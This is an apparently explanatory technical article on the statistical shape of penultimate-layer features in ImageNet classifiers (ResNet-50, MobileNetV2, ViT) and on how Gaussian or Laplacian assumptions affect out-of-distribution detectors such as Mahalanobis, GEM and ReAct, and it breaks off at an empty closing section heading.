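# Are the penultimate-layer features of image classifiers Gaussian or Laplacian, and does it matter for out-of-distribution detection?

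## What are penultimate-layer features, and what would a Gaussian or Laplacian shape mean?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. The networks discussed here usually use the classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. In most classifiers, a long stack of layers turns the picture into a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and a single linear layer then turns that vector into class scores, or logits. The numbers in the vector are the penultimate-layer features, also known as pre-logit features, and each position in the vector is called a unit.

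A classifier gives an answer even when the picture shows none of its classes. The final softmax step converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one over the known classes, leaving no probability for "something else". Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that the result is often a wrong class with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying such pictures. Many detection methods work on the feature vector, and many of these assume that the features follow a particular distribution. They usually assume that the features are Gaussian (normal), and sometimes that the features of unfamiliar pictures are Laplacian, a distribution with heavier tails. Whether the assumption holds depends on the network and on what "distribution" means for a vector of a few thousand numbers.

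### From a photograph to a feature vector

Take a photograph of a golden retriever, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the ResNet family, of which the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, is the usual test case. Its last block adds the output of its convolutions to the block's own input, carried over by a shortcut, and then applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. What comes out is 2048 channels, each a 7×7 grid of non-negative numbers. The network averages each grid. If $a_{i,p}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $p$ before the ReLU, the feature of unit $i$ is

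$$h_i = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} \max(0, a_{i,p}).$$

If channel 17 is zero at forty positions and 4.9 at the nine that cover the dog's head, then its average over all 49 positions is $h_{17} = 0.9$. The linear layer multiplies the 2048 features by a weight matrix and adds a constant for each class. This gives 1,000 logits, which softmax converts to probabilities.

The averaging step goes back to *Network In Network* (2013), where the network produced one map per class and the averages went straight into the softmax. ResNet-50 instead has 2048 maps for 1,000 classes and a linear layer before the softmax, so no unit is designed to represent a particular class. Averaging also discards each channel's peak and spread. A channel equal to 0.9 at all 49 positions would give the same feature as channel 17. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue in *DAVIS* that the discarded peak and spread help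 tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

MobileNetV2, a network for phones and other small devices, ends in much the same way. In the layout given in *MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018), a final convolution expands 320 channels to 1280 on a 7×7 grid, and averaging over the grid leaves 1280 features. The network differs in its non-linearity, ReLU6, which cuts values off at 6 as well as at 0. *Source code for torchvision.models.mobilenetv2*, from the widely used PyTorch library, applies ReLU6 after that last convolution, so every feature lies between 0 and 6.

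The features of a Vision Transformer (ViT) can be negative as well as positive, because no ReLU is applied to them. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into patches (16×16 pixels in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16), turn each patch into a vector, and add an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The transformer's layers mix information among these vectors. The feature vector is the final state of the class token after layer normalization, with 768 units in the Base model and 1024 in the Large one. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's $D$ numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset to each coordinate. Before the gain and offset, every image's vector has almost the same length, $\sqrt{D}$, which is about 27.7 for the Base model and 32 for the Large. A ResNet does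 not constrain the length of its feature vectors in this way.

Models with the same architecture can have different features, depending on how they were trained. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer* lists three checkpoints (sets of trained weights) for ViT-B/16. The first was trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K. The second started from weights learned on other data, and the whole network was then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The third keeps those earlier weights frozen and trains only a linear classifier on top, so the ImageNet-1K labels did not affect its features. Their accuracies are 81.1%, 85.3% and 81.9%, respectively. A histogram labelled "ViT-B/16" could come from any of them, and there is no reason to expect the same shape from all three.

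### Familiar and unfamiliar images

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other distribution, so benchmarks choose OOD datasets by convention. *OpenOOD* (2022) describes the usual practice as treating one whole dataset as ID and other datasets that share no classes with it as OOD. Near-OOD datasets differ from the ID data only in what the images show, while far-OOD datasets also differ clearly in style or domain. When the ID dataset is CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the near-OOD datasets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For ImageNet-1K, *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD, and iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD. Hassan and colleagues add ImageNet-O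 to the near-OOD group and two collections of scenes, SUN and Places, to the far-OOD group. Because papers use different lists, their averages "over the ImageNet benchmark" may not be comparable.

Researchers disagree about whether a picture that shows a known class in an unfamiliar way, such as a blurred photo or a drawing of a dog, counts as OOD. In the full-spectrum setting of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), such pictures count as ID, and a detector has to accept them while still rejecting new classes. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, want the detector to flag them because a change of style can also make the classifier's output unpredictable. The choice of convention doesn't change a picture's features, but it does change which pictures make up the "OOD distribution" whose shape one is trying to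 describe.

A post-hoc detector computes a score from a trained network and compares it with a threshold. It needs no retraining, which matters when the training data are private or training is too expensive to repeat. Two metrics measure its performance. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input, and 50% is chance level.

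A small example shows how FPR95 and AUROC differ. Suppose higher scores mean "more familiar", twenty ID images score 2, 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 23, and four OOD images score 1, 3, 4 and 8.5. A threshold of 5 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images (95%) and one of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%. AUROC is the share of the 80 possible ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image has the higher score. The ID image scores higher in 20 pairs for the OOD image at 1, 19 each for those at 3 and 4, and 15 for the one at 8.5. That makes 73 of the 80 pairs, so AUROC is about 91%.

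Suppose the ID image at 5 drops to 2.5. The threshold must drop with it, so three of the four OOD images are accepted as ID. FPR95 rises to 75%, while AUROC falls only to 89%. In a real test with tens of thousands of images, no single image has this much influence, but the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images still set the threshold. FPR95 therefore depends heavily on the lower tail of the ID scores, and a detector built on a wrong assumption about tails can have a worse FPR95 as a result.

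### The two curves

The Gaussian density with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the Laplacian density with centre $\mu$ and scale $b$ is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2b}\exp\left(-\frac{|z-\mu|}{b}\right).$$

The logarithm of the Gaussian density falls with the square of the distance from the centre, while that of the Laplacian falls linearly. A Laplacian with scale $b$ has variance $2b^2$, so it has the same variance as a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ when $b = \sigma/\sqrt{2}$. At equal variance, the Laplacian has a sharp peak about 1.8 times as high as the Gaussian's, less mass at moderate distances, and much more mass far from the centre.

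| Distance from the mean | Gaussian mass beyond it | Laplacian mass beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 31.7% | 24.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.006% | 0.35% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | 0.085% |

If all 2048 units were Gaussian, an average of 0.13 units per image would be more than four standard deviations from their means, or about one unit in every eight images. If they were all Laplacian, the average would be about seven per image. A score based on the Gaussian density would treat those seven values as extreme, while one based on the Laplacian would treat them as routine. Mondal and colleagues choose the Laplacian for OOD data because its heavier tail gives outliers more probability, and OOD inputs are plausibly outliers.

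Comparing the tails of a Gaussian and a Laplacian only makes sense at equal variance. A Gaussian with standard deviation 2 has 4.6% of its mass more than four units from its mean, thirteen times as much as a Laplacian with standard deviation 1. So the features of OOD images are not necessarily Laplacian just because they spread more widely than those of ID images. Kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, is the usual measure of shape that doesn't depend on width. It is 3 for any Gaussian and 6 for any Laplacian.

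A ResNet's penultimate-layer features cannot be exactly Gaussian or Laplacian, because both distributions put some probability below zero and an average of ReLU outputs is never negative. The size of the mismatch depends on how many standard deviations a unit's mean is above zero. For a unit with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.4, the matching Gaussian has 16% of its mass below zero. At four standard deviations the figure is 0.003%, which is negligible. MobileNetV2 features are also capped at 6, so they have no tail beyond that value.

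Mondal and colleagues accordingly describe some of their histograms as resembling "the positive part" of a Gaussian or of a Laplacian. This most naturally means a curve centred at or near zero, with its left half removed and the rest scaled up to a total mass of one. ReLU instead moves all the negative mass of a Gaussian input to zero, which leaves a spike there. In a ResNet-50, averaging then shrinks the spike, because a feature is exactly zero only if its values at all 49 positions are zero. For a ViT, the phrase applies only after someone drops the negative values or takes absolute values, because the histogram is otherwise two-sided.

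Keeping only the positive half of a distribution also changes its kurtosis. The positive half of a Gaussian centred at zero has kurtosis 3.87, and the positive half of a Laplacian, which is the exponential distribution, has kurtosis 9. The values for the full distributions, 3 and 6, are therefore the wrong reference values for raw ReLU features.

### Which distribution?

"The distribution of the features" can mean at least three things, and a network may look Gaussian in one sense and not in another.

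The pooled histogram combines the values of all units over all images. For ResNet-50 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, that is about 102 million values. The histogram is easy to plot, but it doesn't show which unit or image each value came from. Because it mixes units with small and large variances, its shape may not match the distribution of any single unit in the network.

The distribution of a single unit includes only that unit's values, 50,000 for unit 17 and another 50,000 for unit 18, but it still combines all the classes. If unit 17 averages 0.2 on most classes and 3 on dog breeds, its histogram has a large hump and a small one, even if the values within each class are exactly Gaussian.

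The class-conditional distribution is the joint distribution of the whole feature vector over the images of one class. It includes how units vary together, which single-unit histograms cannot show. If the vector is jointly Gaussian within a class, every unit is Gaussian within that class, but the converse does not hold. For example, let one unit be Gaussian with mean zero, and let another equal the first multiplied by +1 or −1 according to a coin toss. Each unit is Gaussian, but the pairs of values fall on two crossing lines, so the two units are not jointly Gaussian. The class-conditional distribution is also the hardest to estimate. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 training images per class, while the covariance matrix of 2048 units has about 2.1 million distinct entries.

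Detectors differ in which of these distributions they rely on. The Mahalanobis detector, which scores an image by its distance to the nearest class mean in units of the features' covariance, relies on the class-conditional distribution. Müller and Hein state its two assumptions, that the features of each class are jointly Gaussian and that all classes share one covariance matrix. Sharing the matrix makes it feasible to estimate, because all 1.28 million images can be used at once. A pooled histogram with a Gaussian or Laplacian outline does not show whether either assumption holds.

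Feature-shaping detectors pass each feature through a fixed function, such as clipping, before computing a score. Mondal and colleagues' derivation uses the distribution of a single unit and assumes that units are independent of one another given whether the image is ID or OOD. In practice, they apply the same function to every unit and fit its parameters to the values of all units together, so the relevant distribution is the pooled histogram. Independence is a strong assumption for a classifier with 1,000 classes, because units that respond to dogs will tend to have high values on the same images.

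Other detectors assume no particular shape for the features. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from a new feature vector to the closest stored ID features. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it depends on the features only through those class scores. The shape of the features can still affect how well these methods work.

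## Why expect the features of a class to be Gaussian?

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) bases the Mahalanobis detector on the assumption that the features of each class are jointly Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. The paper's justification is that, under this assumption, the correct class probabilities are a softmax of linear scores, which is what the classifier computes in its last step. The algebra is right, but computing a softmax of linear scores does not imply that the features are Gaussian.

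### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

Suppose the feature vector $h$ of an image in class $c$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The logarithm of its density is

$$\log p(h\mid c) = -\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \text{const}.$$

The term that is quadratic in $h$ does not depend on the class. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ by multiplying its density by $\pi_c$, the class's share of the data, and dividing by the sum of the same product over all classes. The quadratic term appears in every product, so it cancels, and

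$$P(c\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top h+b_c)}{\sum_{j}\exp(w_j^\top h+b_j)},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\qquad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c .$$

This is a linear layer followed by softmax. Statisticians call the model linear discriminant analysis. With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters. Its weight vector is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ (lecture notes by Bloch, Davenport and Romberg, 2024). For a single feature $z$ and two equally common classes with means −0.5 and 0.5 and variance 1, the weight is 1 and the bias is 0, so the probability of the second class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

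The quadratic terms cancel only if the classes share a covariance matrix. If each class has its own, the correct scores contain squares and products of features, which a linear layer cannot compute. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) trained a small network on the first four digits of MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals, and gave it only three penultimate units so that they could plot the features. One class spread mainly along one axis while the others did not, and they switched to a separate covariance matrix for each class. A three-unit network judged by eye is poor evidence about a ResNet-50, but in this network the softmax layer did not force the classes to have equal covariances.

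Lee and colleagues concluded from the equivalence that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" a Gaussian distribution within each class, and they were right to hedge.

### Why the converse fails

Suppose the network's output is exactly right, so that $P(c\mid h)$ is the true probability of class $c$ given the features. Dividing the probabilities of two classes gives

$$\frac{p(h\mid a)}{p(h\mid b)}=\frac{\pi_b}{\pi_a}\exp\big((w_a-w_b)^\top h+b_a-b_b\big).$$

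The output therefore fixes the ratio of any two class densities, and nothing else about them. Every set of class densities of the form

$$p(h\mid c)=\frac{1}{\pi_c}\,g(h)\exp(w_c^\top h+b_c)$$

gives the same output, whatever the common factor $g$, so long as each density integrates to one. The classes are Gaussian when $g(h)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h)$, which is the very term that cancelled in the derivation.

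In the single-feature example, we can replace the two Gaussians with the skewed Laplacian densities $0.375\exp(0.5z-|z|)$ and $0.375\exp(-0.5z-|z|)$. The first peaks at zero and falls off at rate 0.5 on the right and 1.5 on the left, and the second is its mirror image. The factor 0.375 makes each integrate to one, because $\int\exp(0.5z-|z|)\,dz=2+\tfrac23=\tfrac83$. The ratio of the first density to the second is $e^z$, as it is for the two Gaussians, so the correct probability is again $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

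| | Gaussian classes | Skewed Laplacian classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | ±0.5 | ±1.33 |
| Variance within a class | 1 | 4.44 |
| Probability of the positive class at $z=2$ | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Probability of the positive class at $z=6$ | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| Share of ID inputs with $z$ beyond ±6 | 1 in 53 million | 1 in 27 |

A classifier trained on either pair ends up with the same weight and bias, so you can't tell the two pairs apart from its output. But an OOD detector should treat an input at $z=6$ very differently in the two cases. Part of the difference in the last row comes from the width of the distributions, which the output doesn't determine either. For example, Gaussians with means ±2 and variance 4 also give the same probabilities, and 2.3% of their inputs lie beyond ±6.

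The Laplacian pair is one of several non-Gaussian examples. In lecture notes from Stanford, Gaussian classes are described as a stronger assumption than a logistic output, which two Poisson classes also produce. For a ResNet, whose features cannot be negative, a more natural alternative is that the units are independent and exponentially distributed within each class. If unit $i$ has mean $1/\lambda_{c,i}$ in class $c$, the log-density is $\sum_i\log\lambda_{c,i}-\sum_i\lambda_{c,i}h_i$. This is linear in $h$, so the correct output is an exact softmax with weights $-\lambda_{c,i}$. An exponential is the positive half of a Laplacian, so the softmax argument would hold for half-Laplacian units as well as for Gaussian ones.

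Training encourages features whose log-density ratios between classes are roughly linear, since the last layer can only use linear scores. But this holds only to the extent that the softmax output matches the true class probabilities, which it doesn't where the network is overconfident. The networks that Müller and Hein examined all end in a softmax, yet one ViT-B/16 came close to the Gaussian assumption while two other transformers, SwinV2 and DeiT3, departed from it strongly, so something other than the last layer must account for the difference.

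### The evidence Lee and colleagues offered

Lee and colleagues also tested the idea on a 34-layer ResNet. They estimated the class means and the shared covariance from the training features, then assigned each test image to the class whose mean was nearest in Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), this rule was as accurate as the network's softmax. They found this striking because a classifier that models the density of each class usually does much worse than one trained directly to separate the classes.

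The skewed Laplacian classes would pass the same test, although they are not Gaussian. Their means are ±1.33, so the nearest-mean rule puts its boundary at zero and gets 75% of inputs right, which is the best any rule can do. Comparing weights would be a stricter check than comparing accuracies. For the Laplacian classes, the formula $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ gives $2.67/4.44=0.6$, while the correct weight is 1. At $z=2$, the fitted Gaussians therefore give the positive class a probability of 77% instead of 88%.

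Their second piece of evidence was a t-SNE plot of CIFAR-10 test features, in which the ten classes formed separate groups. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together when it places high-dimensional points on a plane. An accurate classifier is expected to separate the classes, and t-SNE distorts the shape of a group too much for the plot to show whether it is Gaussian. Their third piece of evidence was that the Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet better than the Euclidean distance did. That is a reason to take the covariance into account, but a covariance matrix describes the spread of non-Gaussian data too.

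In the reviews that NIPS (2018) published, one reviewer said it was unclear whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable and asked why all classes should share a covariance matrix. Another thought the t-SNE plot "kind of obvious" and wanted a better explanation of such large improvements. After the authors replied, both still asked for more analysis or better-controlled experiments.

Later papers treated the tentative "might" as a finding, although no one had tested the class-conditional shape in the meantime. In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) described the Gaussian assumption as empirically validated by the 2018 paper and added a plot made with UMAP, another method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane. Ndiour and colleagues rejected the shared covariance but still treated normality at the penultimate layer as justified.

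### Averaging over positions

Averaging over positions is a separate reason to expect Gaussian features. A ResNet-50 feature is the mean of the values at 49 positions, and by the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent values with the same finite-variance distribution is approximately Gaussian. Lee and colleagues averaged the feature maps at every layer they used, though they gave computational efficiency as the reason.

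If the values at the 49 positions were independent, a histogram of their average would look Gaussian to most people. Suppose each value is a standard Gaussian before the ReLU. After the ReLU, its skewness (a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a Gaussian) is 1.64 and its kurtosis (3 for a Gaussian) is 5.4. Averaging $n$ independent values divides the skewness by $\sqrt n$ and the excess of the kurtosis over 3 by $n$. For $n=49$, the skewness drops to 0.23 and the kurtosis to 3.05.

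However, values at different positions in a photograph are correlated. If a channel responds to fur, it responds at many neighbouring positions when a dog fills the frame and at hardly any when the dog is small. When every pair of positions has correlation $\rho$, the mean of $n$ values has the same variance as the mean of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, 49 positions are equivalent to 4.6 independent ones. As a rough guide to shape, that would leave a skewness of about 0.8. Adding positions wouldn't remove the skewness, because averaging removes only the variation that differs from position to position. The variation they share, which here comes from the size of the dog, keeps whatever distribution it has in the class.

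The ReLU can make a feature non-Gaussian even when positions are uncorrelated. If a channel is positive at each position with probability 2%, independently of the others, all 49 values are zero in 37% of images ($0.98^{49}$), so the feature has a spike at zero that no Gaussian has. Channels that respond to something rarely present in a class will tend to behave like this, and in a network with 1,000 classes, many channels are probably irrelevant to any given class. The averaging argument works best for channels that are active over most of the image in most images of the class.

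The argument from the central limit theorem is also stronger for single units than for the whole feature vector. A version of the theorem exists for vectors, but its error bounds grow with the number of dimensions, and here the mean of 49 terms has 2048 dimensions. The argument doesn't apply to the ViTs described earlier, because their features are not averages over positions.

### The tightening of classes late in training

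Training often continues after a network classifies every training image correctly. Researchers have observed that in this phase the features of each class move closer to their mean, while the class means become more equally spaced, with more equal angles between them. They call this neural collapse. It is consistent with each class forming one compact cluster, so it seems to support the Gaussian assumption.

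But shrinking a class's features uniformly toward their mean does not change the shape of their distribution. If every feature vector moves to a hundredth of its former distance from the class mean, the kurtosis of each unit stays the same. So does every Mahalanobis distance within the class, because the covariance shrinks too. A fully collapsed class is a single point, which is the limit of both a narrowing Gaussian and a narrowing Laplacian. Collapse also concerns the training images, whereas a detector must also accept the test images of a class, which usually scatter more widely.

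Neural collapse offers another explanation for the accuracies that Lee and colleagues reported. A collapsed network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean, so a nearest-mean rule should agree with its softmax whatever the shape of the classes. Müller and Hein mention a conjecture that early neural collapse, caused by normalizing features during training, helps OOD detection. That could be true simply because tighter classes leave more room between them.

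None of these reasons restricts the features of OOD images. The softmax argument compares only known classes. In the single-feature example, the classifier would be the same if every OOD input had $z=6$, or every one had $z=0$. Neural collapse concerns images of the training classes. The averaging argument is the only one that doesn't use labels, so it could in principle apply to OOD images too, but it doesn't give their mean or covariance. An OOD dataset also mixes whatever kinds of images its makers collected, and a mixture of Gaussians with different means is generally not Gaussian.

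### A guarantee for Gaussian classes

Morteza and Li worked out what a detector gains if the assumption is true. They take $k$ equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, and define the ideal detector as one that accepts an input when its ID density is above a threshold. Write $d(h,\mu)$ for the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$. Their score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), is

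$$\mathrm{GEM}(h)=\log S(h),\qquad S(h)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 d(h,\mu_j)^2\big).$$

For such classes, GEM equals the logarithm of the ID density plus a constant, so a threshold on GEM makes the same decisions as the ideal detector. A weighted version covers classes of unequal size. The Mahalanobis detector keeps only the largest term of the sum, so its score differs from GEM, but by at most $\log k$, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes. The difference had little effect in practice. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the FPR95 of a WideResNet was 57.03% with GEM and 57.01% with the Mahalanobis score.

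They also prove that the energy score need not follow the density, because it leaves out the quadratic term that cancelled earlier. With the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and their matching biases, the energy score equals the log-density plus $\tfrac12h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, up to a constant. In the single-feature example, it rises as $z$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the most remote inputs get the most ID-like scores. Real networks didn't match the theory consistently. GEM had a much lower FPR95 than the energy score on CIFAR-100 (57.0% against 73.6%) but a higher one on CIFAR-10 (37.2% against 33.0%).

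One possible reason is that the features are not Gaussian. Another is that the "ideal" detector is ideal only for some OOD data. When the OOD density is known, the best rule thresholds the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density. Thresholding the ID density alone is equivalent only if that ratio rises whenever the ID density does. This holds if the OOD density is constant, or if there is a single Gaussian class and the OOD features follow a wider Gaussian with the same mean, but it need not hold for real OOD images. The "ideal" detector accepts OOD images whose features land near a class mean as readily as it accepts real members of the class.

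If the classes are not Gaussian, GEM still ranks inputs by the density of the fitted Gaussians, which may differ from the ranking by true density. For example, if a class has two independent units, both centred at zero with equal variances, the point (2, 2) is more typical than (3, 0) under a Gaussian, because its squared distance from the centre is 8 rather than 9. If the units are Laplacian, (3, 0) is more typical, because the density depends on the sum of the absolute values, which is 3 for (3, 0) and 4 for (2, 2). The two rankings can also agree by chance. For the skewed Laplacian classes, both the true density and the fitted one fall steadily with distance from zero, so GEM would order all inputs correctly.

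For their main theorem, Morteza and Li assume in addition that the OOD features are a single Gaussian with mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and the same covariance as the classes. Let $\alpha_i$ be half the Mahalanobis distance from $\mu_{\text{out}}$ to the mean of class $i$. The first bound is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{out}}[S]\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(P_{\text{out}}\big(d(h,\mu_{\text{out}})\ge\alpha_i\big)+e^{-\alpha_i^2/2}\Big).$$

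We can prove the bound by splitting OOD points according to their distance from $\mu_{\text{out}}$. A point within $\alpha_i$ of $\mu_{\text{out}}$ is at least $\alpha_i$ from the mean of class $i$, so that class adds at most $e^{-\alpha_i^2/2}$ to the point's score. For points farther out, the class adds at most 1. The proof doesn't assume that OOD features are Gaussian, so the bound holds for any OOD distribution, though heavier tails loosen it. With one unit, one class and means 8 standard deviations apart, the bound is 0.04% for Gaussian OOD features and 0.38% for Laplacian ones.

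In many dimensions the first bound is much weaker. Gaussian features with 512 units lie about $\sqrt{512}\approx 22.6$ from their mean in Mahalanobis distance. In one of Morteza and Li's simulations, with 512 units and class means 10 from the OOD mean, $\alpha_i$ is 5, so practically all OOD points lie farther than $\alpha_i$ from their mean. The bound is then about $k$, which $S$ cannot exceed anyway. For 2048 units, the means would have to be more than 90 apart for the bound to be informative.

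Their second bound caps the gap between the average scores of ID and OOD inputs at $\sum_i\alpha_i$, so the gap must vanish as the OOD mean approaches the class means. This bound limits how well detection can work, and its proof does rely on Gaussians with equal covariance. Without that condition, the bound can fail. For example, if OOD inputs share the mean of a single one-dimensional Gaussian class but have ten times its standard deviation, every $\alpha_i$ is zero, yet the average score is 0.71 for ID inputs and 0.10 for OOD inputs.

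Both bounds concern average scores, but FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID inputs. The first bound, which holds even if the OOD features aren't Gaussian, doesn't involve the ID scores. If the features of a class have heavier tails than the fitted Gaussian, some of its images will get very low scores, and the threshold may have to drop far enough to accept OOD images too.

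## What do the histograms show for ResNet, MobileNet and ViT?

A softmax classifier can have Gaussian features, Laplacian features or neither, so the shape for a given network has to be measured. In *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025) plotted histograms of the penultimate-layer features of four ImageNet-1K classifiers, comparing ImageNet with OOD datasets for each. They interpreted the histograms of all four the same way in the extended 2026 version. The OOD images come from a benchmark of eight datasets: Species, iNaturalist, SUN, Places, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O, Textures and MNIST.

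| Network | ID features | OOD features | Does it fit a case in their theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Positive part of a Gaussian | Positive part of a Gaussian with a different variance | Yes |
| ResNet-50 | Positive part of a Gaussian | Positive part of a Laplacian | Yes |
| MobileNetV2 | Laplacian | Laplacian | No |
| ViT-L/16 | Gaussian with heavy weight at zero | Gaussian with heavy weight at zero | No |

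Of the three networks, only ResNet-50 shows Gaussian features for in-distribution (ID) images and Laplacian features for out-of-distribution images. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that MobileNetV2 and ViT-L/16 do not fit the cases they analysed, all of which have Gaussian ID features, but say their detector still works well on both. They cite the histograms in *VRA* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that ID features are roughly Gaussian, though *VRA* does not describe those histograms as Gaussian.

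The histograms of the two ViTs differ although the models share a design. ViT-L/16 is larger, but the two checkpoints may also differ in how they were trained, and one histogram per size isn't enough to separate the two effects.

### Reading a shape by eye

All four readings are visual judgments. Mondal and colleagues write that the histograms "resemble" a distribution or "appear" to follow one, and they report no fitted parameters, goodness-of-fit measures or statistical tests. They also give one reading per network for all the OOD datasets, although there is little reason to expect MNIST's handwritten digits and iNaturalist's plants to produce the same shape.

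The tails of a histogram are hard to judge by eye unless the vertical axis is logarithmic. On a linear axis, a Laplacian drawn with a peak 10 cm high is about a third of a millimetre high at four standard deviations from the centre, and a Gaussian with the same peak height is 0.03 mm high. A reader therefore compares the peaks and shoulders of the two histograms and sees almost nothing of the tails, which matter most for FPR95.

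The caption for ViT-B/16 describes "the positive part of a Gaussian" without explaining what happened to the negative values. Mondal and colleagues may have plotted only the positive half, or they may have plotted absolute values, since the 2026 version of their detector sets its breakpoints from quantiles of the absolute feature values. Taking absolute values would hide any asymmetry. Leaving out the negative half would hide its tail, so a distribution with a Gaussian right half and a Laplacian left half would look Gaussian.

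Layer normalization makes the ViT-B/16 result harder to interpret. It standardizes every image's vector, so before the learned gain and offset are applied, the pooled histograms of ID and OOD images must have practically the same variance. The different variances that Mondal and colleagues saw can only come from the gain and offset. For example, suppose half the units have a gain of 1, the other half have a gain of 0.5, and all offsets are zero. An image whose squared length is split equally between the two halves then has a mean squared feature of 0.625, while one with 80% of it in the low-gain half has 0.4. A narrower histogram for OOD images would then mean that more of their response is in low-gain units, not that their response is weaker overall.

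"Gaussian with heavy weight at zero" is also closer to "Laplacian" than it sounds. If half of all values are practically zero and the rest follow a Gaussian centred at zero, the overall kurtosis is 6, the same as a Laplacian's. Readers could describe such a histogram as either a Gaussian with a spike or a Laplacian, and kurtosis would not distinguish the two. The descriptions of the ViT-L/16 and MobileNetV2 histograms may therefore differ less than their wording suggests.

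### The percentiles of ResNet-50 features

Published percentiles for ResNet-50 can be used to check the claim that ID features look Gaussian. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) introduced a detector that clips every feature at an upper limit before computing the logits. The paper sets the limit at a percentile of the ID features and lists its value for seven percentiles. The same limit applies to every unit, so these are percentiles of the pooled histogram.

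The table below compares their values with the positive halves of a Gaussian and a Laplacian, both centred at zero and scaled to match the 65th percentile.

| Percentile | ResNet-50, ID images | Half-Gaussian | Half-Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 65th | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80th | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 85th | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 90th | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| 95th | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.43 |
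| 99th | 2.25 | 1.38 | 2.19 |

Up to the 80th percentile, the features are slightly closer to the half-Gaussian. From the 95th percentile on, they follow the half-Laplacian and slightly exceed it. One feature in a hundred is above 2.25, whereas under the half-Gaussian only about one in 40,000 would be. Several of the published values look rounded, but rounding could not explain such a large gap. A Gaussian centred above zero would fit the tail even worse.

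So the ID features of this ResNet-50 have roughly Laplacian tails, contrary to the reading by Mondal and colleagues. The two groups may have used different checkpoints or different ImageNet images. They may also both be right about the part of the distribution they looked at, since a histogram on ordinary axes mostly shows the bulk of the values, where the Gaussian fits slightly better. In that case, the contrast between ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 in the first table could come partly from judging the fit by the bulk rather than the tails.

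The percentiles also conflict with the model Sun and colleagues used to explain their detector. They treat each ID feature as a rectified Gaussian (a Gaussian value with negatives replaced by zero). A rectified Gaussian that matches the 65th and 99th percentiles has mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.90 before rectification, so 43% of features would be exactly zero. But the measured 10th percentile is 0.06, so fewer than 10% can be zero. The model leaves out the averaging over positions, and that averaging removes most of the exact zeros.

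### Uneven units on unfamiliar images

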